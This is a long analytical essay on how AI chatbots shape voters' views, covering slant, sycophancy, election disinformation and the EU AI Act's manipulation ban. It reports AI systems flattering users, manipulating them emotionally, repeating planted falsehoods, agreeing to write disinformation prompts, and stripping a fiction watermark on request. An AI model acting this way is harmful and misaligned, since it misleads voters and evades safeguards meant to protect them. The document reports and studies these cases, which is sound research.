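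A chatbot can also present campaign material as news, which is a more serious problem for judging influence. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that when NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that calls itself a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race, within a group of 37 that a security firm had identified. ChatGPT cited at least one of their articles in 19 answers, about half of NPR's test. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so companies can limit this problem through their choice of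 sources.

NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. Their owners deliberately planted one-sided pages. Separately, ChatGPT picked those pages and dropped the context that might have made a reader suspicious. McCann may really have had the most detailed plan. Under the hidden-influence account, the sites' owners manipulated the voter, and ChatGPT passed the influence on without anyone at OpenAI wanting McCann to win.

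The Dewey Square researchers also found that the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources when asked about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made. That may be partly because such criticisms appear mostly on partisan sites. If so, a question can slant an answer by limiting which relevant pages are available to retrieve.

Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often saying the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates who matched their stated views. None gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that the test set out to provoke such answers and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for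 advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a week in September. Both points concern how many voters get such lists, but neither explains why the independent did not get one.

Fortune's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* described a much larger study from the 2024 campaign, in which researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day and found the models "sensitive to steering". Some MIT researchers are now studying how answers vary between users, but they told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

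### Slant that users did not ask for

None of these audits measured whether slanted answers change anyone's mind. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade, but the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study compared the same people before and after the conversation, so some of the change could come from thinking about the candidates for several minutes. It could also come from accurate information that happened to favour one side.

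In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues controlled the slant more closely by giving 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants formed opinions on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end). In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it went against their own party's. In the budget task, the conservative chatbot tended to turn the conversation towards veterans and safety, and the liberal one towards education and welfare. This was a form of filtering, because each chatbot gave some services more of the conversation without having to deny that the others mattered.

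Writing assistants influence people by suggesting how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested either favourable or unfavourable continuations. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

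*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 2,582 people and political topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers also showed some participants similar suggestions as ordinary text. This had less effect than the interactive assistant, so exposure to new arguments can't account for the whole shift. Perhaps people come to believe what they have just written, even when a program wrote part of it.

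The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, and the warning did not reduce the effect. This matters for any rule that relies on disclosure. According to the hidden-influence account, people who know that an assistant is biased can allow for it. But if the warned participants understood the warning, they knew about the bias and were influenced just as much. A defender of the account could answer that they knew of the bias in general but didn't recognise it in the sentences they accepted.

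### Nudges that adjust to each person

An ordinary nudge, such as a canteen putting fruit at the front, is the same for everyone, and anyone can see it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in *"Hypernudge": Big Data as a mode of regulation by design* (2017) for a nudge that a system tailors to one person and keeps adjusting as data comes in. The system changes what that person sees next based on how they and others have responded.

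For example, a news app could notify a reader at seven in the morning, at noon or at ten at night, with calm or alarming wording. The app tries all six combinations, and she opens 30% of the alarming messages sent at night but only 10% of the others. From then on it mostly sends her alarming messages at night, and occasionally tries something else in case her habits change. Her neighbour gets calm messages at breakfast. The reader may come to feel that the news is getting worse, though the same articles are available to both of them.

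Yeung worries that this is very powerful and very hard to see. Nobody can inspect a selection shown to one person for one evening the way a critic can photograph the canteen. The reader is formally free to ignore the messages, but the app has chosen them because she tends not to ignore messages like these.

It is less certain whether hypernudges change political opinions much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added only 0.4 points to their effect. That result may not apply to hypernudges, because notifications work differently from arguments and a system that adjusts for months has more chances to find what works than a chatbot with a short user profile. To measure the effect, a platform would have to switch off the adjustment for a random group of users and compare their opinions with other users' after some months.

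Flattery is probably the form of adjustment that chatbot users meet most often. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them regardless of merit. Post-training easily produces it, because people comparing replies tend to prefer those that match their own views (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested its political effects on 3,285 people. After short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The shift towards extremes came mainly from the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts, while its validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot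 unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

A chatbot that flatters its users can slant its answers in opposite directions for two neighbours, and both will think it fair. A national average of its answers might show no slant. Flattery also fits poorly with the idea that manipulation steers people towards the manipulator's goal, because the chatbot repeats the user's own opinion in a stronger form, and the company's interest is in having the user return.

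Some products go further to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In more than a third of them, the app answered the goodbye with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. Designers call such features dark patterns, and EU law restricts deceptive interfaces on online platforms. These tactics carry no political message, but they give any slant in the app's replies more time to influence the user. A search assistant that ends every answer with a suggested question also prolongs the conversation, though with less pressure, and influences what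 the user thinks about next.

### Whether a filter can be neutral

The case against neutral filters is short:

1. Every summary leaves out some relevant facts.
2. To decide which, it needs some standard of what matters.
3. In politics, people disagree about what matters.
4. So every political summary favours some people's standard over others'.

A bus passenger and a motorist could both read the same accurate 100-word summary of the transport tax and feel that it missed the point. Letting an algorithm choose what to include doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking pages by popularity or links also applies a standard for what matters. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because it leaves voters to rely on whatever they find next and favours candidates who are already well known.

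The argument rules out a summary that everyone would accept as neutral, but some summaries are still more slanted than others. Omitting the colour of the trams is a better choice than omitting the £300, and the passenger and the motorist would probably both agree. Premise 3 is also false for many of the questions voters ask. For example, a list of the candidates for governor is either complete or incomplete, and the registration deadline is the same for everyone.

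Chatbots should also be compared with the filters people already use. Morgan Wack, a researcher on digital persuasion quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), said that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". In NPR's test, chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and these went unchallenged less often in chatbot answers than in search results. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, Jaidka and Furniturewala found more partisan bias in Google News than in the news that ChatGPT-4o selected, though the chatbot's selection was less relevant. In British trials reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves.

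These results suggest that moving from search to chatbots need not leave voters worse informed, but they are less reassuring about the concentration of influence. A search engine shows readers ten results with different slants, while a chatbot gives one answer, and a few companies supply most chatbots. A small bias in the same direction across millions of people could matter more than large biases that cancel out.

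### Substitutes for neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that if strict neutrality is out of reach, developers need something else to aim for. Most proposals in this debate fall under four ideas.

Balance means giving each side a fair share of the answer. This works reasonably well for the transport tax, which has two sides on the ballot. It is harder in a primary with nine candidates. It is also harder when one side's factual claims are mostly false, because equal space makes weak claims look respectable. Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides.

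A developer could instead state its values openly, as a newspaper with a known political line does. Readers can then allow for the slant, although the experiments with writing assistants suggest that they don't do this well. A developer also can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, and slants from training often go unnoticed.

Drawing on many sources spreads the choice among publishers and lets readers check it. But the sources also need to be independent of each other, because an answer could cite four of the ten sites promoting Democrats and look well researched. Going by the click rates, hardly anyone opens the links. Developers have tried paying for better sources, but in Columbia Journalism Review's 2025 test of eight AI search tools, licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citations.

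A stricter version limits the chatbot to a vetted collection. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of US elections. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Users rated it accurate and unbiased. Compared with another group, they reported less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences. The charity Vote Smart launched a similar chatbot, Civic Sage, in April 2026 (BriefGlance, *Can AI Be Nonpartisan?*, 2026). Such tools shift the filtering to the people who compile the collection, whose work can at least be inspected.

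The last idea is user control, such as a setting that lets the voter choose between a summary of the main arguments, the case for each side and a plain list of sources. This respects her judgement more than the other ideas do. But most people keep the default, so the company still decides for them, and those who change it may choose whichever version flatters them.

### How developers measure even-handedness

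Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests that differ only in their political side. One request might be for an essay on why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other for the same essay about the Republican approach. A grading model judges whether the two replies show equal effort and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

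For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with phrasing that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the replies for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the slant in the user's question. Checking for the last fault makes the evaluation a partial test for flattery. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in replies to political questions.

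Forum AI's graders were less generous, judging nearly a quarter of the answers not neutral, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. They found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to lean left and Grok right. Ordinary users give similar verdicts. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and on many questions both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant. They saw less slant when the researchers prompted the models to be more neutral.

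Governments are beginning to demand neutrality, and each company's own tests tend to show that it has nearly achieved it. Both are reasons to have users judge instead, but users may mistake agreement for neutrality. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased. A developer that trained its models to satisfy such judges could make them more flattering instead of fairer. Having people from both sides judge the same answer reduces this risk, but doesn't address answers that vary with the user.

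Critics also object to using AI models as graders. Anthropic had a Claude model grade Claude and its competitors, and a grader will miss any blind spots it shares with the model it is judging. Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and reported similar results, which is better evidence against favouritism than against a slant shared by all these models. Older tests avoided graders by giving models multiple-choice political questionnaires. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely, as they do in real conversations.

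OpenAI also left web search out of its test, reasoning that separate systems retrieve and choose sources. The Kalamazoo Beacon got into ChatGPT's answers through those steps, so a model could do very well on the test and still recommend McCann based on a campaign site. Paired requests also have a gap, because they compare the two sides only with each other. An essay for the transport tax and one against it could be equally long, polite and well argued, and get full marks, even if neither mentioned that the council could pay for the buses out of its reserves.

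## Disinformation: definitions that depend on falsehood and intent

Policies on disinformation deal mostly with content that is false and that someone spreads on purpose. They generally don't cover a one-sided essay that leaves out the council's reserves but says nothing false. Falsehood may be a firmer basis for a rule than manipulation, because a fact-checker can look up whether a statement is true. However, these policies also depend on why someone posted the statement, which a fact-checker can't look up, and some covert campaigns contain no false statements.

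### Four terms and some hard cases

*Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, defines three of the usual terms. Misinformation is false information shared without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information knowingly shared to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm, such as a candidate's medical records leaked by a hacker. "Misinformation" is also used more broadly for false information shared with any motive. This broader use is more practical because people can apply the word before they know who started a claim.

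The European Commission's definition of disinformation includes misleading content, and the motive can be economic or political gain. The definition therefore covers scandals about politicians that a website owner invents only to sell advertising.

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). FIMI is a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could harm political processes. State or non-state actors can carry it out, and the content can be true. Investigators look for conduct such as fake identities, forged news logos and groups of accounts that post the same thing at the same minute, so officials don't have to rule on whether a political claim is true. They still have to decide what counts as "manipulative".

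| Case | Misinformation | Disinformation | Malinformation | FIMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes up a date on which the transport tax will end | Yes | No, because nobody meant to deceive | No | No |
| A chatbot repeats a lie that a foreign agency planted online | Yes | The planted lie is, but the chatbot's answer isn't | No | The agency's campaign is |
| A foreign agency uses fake accounts to spread a true story about a mayor's free holidays | Only if the fake accounts make it misleading | Only if the fake accounts make it misleading | Yes, if the aim is to harm the mayor | Yes |
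| A site labelled as satire invents a speech by the mayor | Not while readers can see the label | No | No | No |

Every word of the story about the free holidays may be accurate, but readers will think hundreds of local people are angry, when in fact a few foreign officials wrote all the posts. If "misleading" includes a false impression of who is speaking, the campaign is disinformation after all. Under the hidden-influence account, it would also be manipulation, for much the same reason.

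FIMI excludes domestic campaigns. The owners of the Kalamazoo Beacon, the supposed local news site that promoted one candidate for Congress, are still unknown. The site could be part of a FIMI campaign if a foreign government runs it, but not if a donor in Michigan does, even though readers and chatbots see the same pages either way.

Coordination can also be hard to prove. According to IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026), an analysis counted 605 copied or near-identical posts on X that helped spread a false claim about Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The analysis found no independent proof that anyone had organised the posts. Political supporters often copy each other's posts without instructions, so identical wording is weak evidence of coordination.

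Satire depends on a label that can be removed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how one version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake government memo about elections but offered a copy with a watermark calling it fictional. A faster version of ChatGPT then removed the watermark on request, a gap that OpenAI has since closed. The labelled memo deceived nobody, but anyone who posted the clean copy as genuine would be spreading disinformation, even though the memo's text was the same.

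### Falsehood without lying

The made-up end date for the tax fits the definition of misinformation, but that says little about what went wrong. Developers usually call such errors hallucinations. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that this is the wrong word, and that Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, or indifference to truth, fits better. Their argument runs roughly like this:

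1. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Someone who hallucinates has a faulty perception of the world.
2. A language model produces text that resembles what people write, and it does so by the same process whether the result is true or false.
3. The model is therefore neither hiding the truth nor misperceiving it. Its output is indifferent to truth.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" separates "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention. Even a system without a mind can produce soft bullshit.

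Premise 2 is weaker for current chatbots than for models that have completed only the first stage of training. Post-training can reward accurate answers, and a chatbot with web search will usually change what it tells the voter about the tax if the council's page changes, so it is at least responsive to evidence. Hicks and colleagues could answer that it responds to the page rather than the tax, and would follow a forged page just as readily. But people also rely on documents they can't check, and few would call them indifferent to truth for that. The test of indifference is whether they notice signs of forgery, and chatbots sometimes do. NPR reported that when researchers asked ChatGPT about a petition in Taiwan, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

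Indifference is therefore a matter of degree, and it may describe developers better than models. A company that trains a chatbot on approval and never measures accuracy is indifferent, in the ordinary sense, to whether its answers are true. A rule based on indifference would let regulators penalise carelessness about truth without proving an intention to deceive. But indifference can produce true statements as well as false ones, so they would still have to establish whether an answer was wrong and whether the mistake mattered.

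### The fake accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account in the name of one of Talarico's former pupils posted a video in which the former pupil appeared to say that Talarico had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. The accusation was false. The fact-checking site Lead Stories reached the real man by phone the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026). He said that he was not the person in the video, that Talarico had been a great teacher, and that he had never seen him behave improperly with any pupil. He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page. A detection tool rated both clips in the post more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, and the lips didn't quite match the sound.

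The video mixed the lie with facts that anyone could confirm. Talarico did teach language arts at that school from 2011 to 2013, and the man was his pupil. A voter who looked up these details would have found them correct and might have trusted the rest.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. She writes that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. In the previous election, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic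 states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence.

An Associated Press report in MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), described other videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) described videos that used deepfakes of celebrities to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats.

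The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The question was awkward because a video accusing Talarico did exist by then. An answer could have reported the video accurately by adding that nobody had confirmed who was speaking, but it would be false to report an accusation by a former pupil, because no former pupil had made one.

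Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no reports on the claim from established outlets. Researchers use the term "data void" for cases where people are asking about something on which reliable sources have not yet published anything. Brandt thinks chatbots should tell users when little information is available, as many search engines do. The AI Overview instead cited pages that never mentioned the claim. This was not an isolated error. According to NPR, a study from Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

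Under the definitions, Storm-1516's video was disinformation and part of a FIMI campaign, while the chatbots' answers were misinformation. A reader of those answers had no way to tell the difference, and had less reason for suspicion than someone who saw the video on X, where an unknown account was the only source. Google and Microsoft clearly didn't intend this, but in September both had announced safeguards for the midterms, so they could hardly call the problem unforeseeable. Brandt considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or benefited from them by chance.

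### The invented reporters

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shut down two influence operations that used ChatGPT. One was Russian and ran a supposed think tank that covertly spread propaganda against Ukraine, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In the other, Iranian operatives invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to write their personas and articles, and offered the articles to editors at small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed puts the number of fabricated stories at almost 100.

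The outlets were in several countries. Radio Farda's Persian-language report *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* gives OpenAI's count of 12 websites that published or republished the articles, an average of about eight each. The title of Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* indicates that some were in the United States. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

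Governments hid their role in published articles long before chatbots. Brandt recalls that Russia used a false persona to place articles in real alternative news sites in 2016, and in 2020 recruited real freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for. The freelancers wrote fluent English, but they had to be paid, and any of them might have become suspicious and told others. ChatGPT supplied the English without that risk. The Jerusalem Post reported in October 2026 that OpenAI saw the benefit to such operators in scale, efficiency, fluency and editing.

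The network also wrote social media comments that, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), described America as the aggressor, Iran as a victim that stood up to pressure, and Israel as an unreliable ally. These are mostly opinions that many people hold sincerely and that a fact-checker could not mark as false. The deception was about who was speaking. A definition based on falsehood would cover the fabricated stories but have trouble with the comments, while FIMI covers both.

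OpenAI could investigate because the operatives had used its service, which gave it evidence the editors never saw. An operation that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no such record with any company. Published cases cover only the operations that were caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are overall.

### How planted pages reach chatbot answers

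Online material can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways, neither of which requires breaking into a system. Developers may collect it as training text, in which case it takes months to have an effect and is hard to remove. Or the chatbot's search tool may find it within hours, which is the more likely explanation in the Talarico case.

A planted page has little influence on a model's answers about a subject that reliable sources have covered well, because the model also draws on those sources. It has more influence in a data void, where few reliable sources exist. A working paper by Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that models may do much better on such questions once their training data includes fact-checks.

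The problem gets worse when many sites copy a false claim. NewsGuard tested Claude on a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* reports that the claim came from a Russian influence operation and that 11 sites in the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites posing as news outlets, had spread it. Ukrainian officials reported 70 deaths across all the country's borders in about four years.

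Suppose a reader puts the odds against such a claim at 100 to 1 and thinks each independent report doubles the odds that it is true. Eleven independent reports would multiply those odds by 2¹¹ = 2,048, making the claim about 20 times more likely to be true than false. But if all eleven sites copied one source, they count as only one report, and the odds are still 50 to 1 against. A chatbot doesn't necessarily calculate like this, but when it writes "several outlets report", it encourages the user to count each report as independent evidence.

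In July 2024, ten leading AI models repeated falsehoods linked to Storm-1516 in about 32% of NewsGuard's tests, according to Lawfare. Chatbots did better in NPR's more recent test, which used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. The summaries' weaker results are a concern because far more people see such summaries than ask a chatbot about politics.

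In that test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, since Claude may be more likely both to cite them and to fail when few other sources are available.

Influence can also enter training text without any planted falsehood. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control over the media, and found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. Much of the text behind those answers may be accurate and openly published, so people can get slanted answers without misinformation or coordinated fake accounts.

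### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested AI systems on election falsehoods between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, drawing on the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers. They presented six chatbots with familiar claims, such as that voting machines are rigged or that non-citizens vote in large numbers. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning.

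Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that this surprised him because he had expected the chatbots' tendency to flatter users to prevail. The chatbots did flatter users, often by praising their patriotism, but they also presented the facts. ISD found something similar when it put misleading claims to chatbots. Muse Spark and Gemini gave ambiguous or hedged answers about a fifth of the time, but no model affirmed the claims in more than 4% of cases.

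Half of the answers in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccurate detail or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

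These results are more consistent with the Talarico case than they first appear. Claims about rigged machines have circulated for years, and training data includes many rebuttals of them, but nobody had rebutted the Talarico video when NewsGuard asked its questions. Norden expects most new falsehoods about election procedures to repeat old themes, which would make them easier for chatbots to handle, but he agreed that false claims about particular candidates are a different problem.

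The same companies' products made false images much more readily. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box and of a raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots refused to write a hundred prompts for such images at once, but Grok agreed, responding that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities. Some tools only appeared to refuse. Runway drew a scene of tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary post, and Gemini put the ballots back when asked.

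The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves, and some invented a photographer or an event to go with the picture. Since August 2026, California has required AI companies to put hidden labels in the images they generate, but a label only helps if something reads it. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in October that most chatbots weren't checking for one. Gemini, the exception in the August tests, checked for the label and said it couldn't be sure when there wasn't one.

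Companies dispute such tests. When Full Fact found chatbots giving false information about AI-made images, Google said that the charity had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its consumer product consistently debunked the same claims. The choice of channel affects the results, but a company that retests after a complaint already knows which questions to expect.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

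Six days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of tests. The two findings are compatible because the Brennan Center's prompts were about election fraud and NewsGuard's were about candidates, and a safeguard for one subject may not cover the other. NewsGuard also tested a new generator, which may lack an older product's safeguards.

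### Whether false content changes elections

It doesn't follow that any of this affects votes. Some researchers think that the supply of false content was never what limited its influence. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The internet already contained far more false stories than anyone could read before AI made them cheaper.
2. To change an opinion, a false story has to reach someone who doesn't already agree with it and is willing to believe it.
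3. Most people who consume such stories seek them out because they already agree.
4. Making more stories, or more realistic ones, therefore changes few opinions.

The elections of 2024 seemed to support this. More than 60 countries voted that year, and the Munich Security Conference judged the impact of AI disinformation negligible. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* concluded that the worst predictions for the American election had not come true. These assessments are good evidence against a catastrophe, but small effects are hard to detect because nobody could observe how people would have voted without the fakes.

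The 2024 elections are also an uncertain guide to later ones. The Munich Security Conference attributed the small impact partly to people's news and voting habits, which supports the sceptics. But it also credited laws, restraint by companies and campaigns, and the limits of the technology, and several of these have weakened. Norden said that AI companies' joint promises before the 2024 election had become hard to find online, and the October tests showed that some safeguards had loosened. Campaigners are also less restrained. A conservative nonprofit openly released AI-generated advertisements attacking Talarico. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that they skewed his words and positions.

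Figures from France allow a rough comparison of supply with distribution. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* compared Storm-1516's activity there in two periods of four months:

| | Previous four months | December 2024 to March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stories | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Posts spreading them | 938 | 38,877 | 41 times |
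| Views | 845,000 | 55.8 million | 66 times |

The number of stories grew much less than the number of posts, so most of the increase in posts probably came from distributing stories more widely, as the sceptics would expect. This is only partly reassuring, because AI can also help with distribution, as when the Iranian network used it to write comments. View counts also don't measure how many different people watched something, let alone how many changed their minds. Even if the Talarico video's 850,000 first-day views had all come from different Texans, those viewers would have amounted to less than 5% of the state's registered voters, and many were presumably not Texans.

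Chatbots pose a stronger challenge to premise 3. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a candidate faces accusations may have no opinion yet, and isn't looking for a story that confirms one. By the 2024 British election, 32% of chatbot users were using them for information relevant to their vote, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If a planted claim gets into a chatbot's answer, it reaches people who would never have followed the account that posted it. The earlier experiments also suggest that people are poor at telling a chatbot's false claims from its true ones.

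For the conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's tests, it is plausible that such answers are rare and soon corrected, and that the same chatbots rebut falsehoods far more often than they repeat them. This is less reassuring for a false accusation during early voting, because people who vote before the correction appears can't take their votes back. Nobody has shown that the Talarico answers changed any votes. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many people asked the question in those hours, and only Google and Microsoft can provide that figure.

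The Brennan Center argues that deepfakes gradually weaken confidence in elections, even if no single one changes a result. *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that alarm about AI could itself reduce people's trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. A public warning about fake videos might make voters slower to believe true accusations as well as false ones.

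## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, regulates how AI systems influence people, whereas definitions of disinformation concern what people publish and why. Article 5 lists the practices that the Act bans outright, and the first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

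The reach of these prohibitions depends on a few phrases that the AI Act mostly leaves undefined. The European Commission explains how it reads them in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which it published in February 2025 and formally adopted in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) points out.

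### The five conditions

A practice falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide otherwise than they would have.
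4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

The Commission lists the first four as conditions and adds the fifth in its explanation of them.

The first condition is easy to meet. It covers the provider that puts a system on the market and the deployer that uses it, and free open-source systems are not exempt. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and deployers not to bypass them. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have a deployer's duties. The ban therefore doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot to help her persuade her brother, but it still applies to the company that supplies the chatbot.

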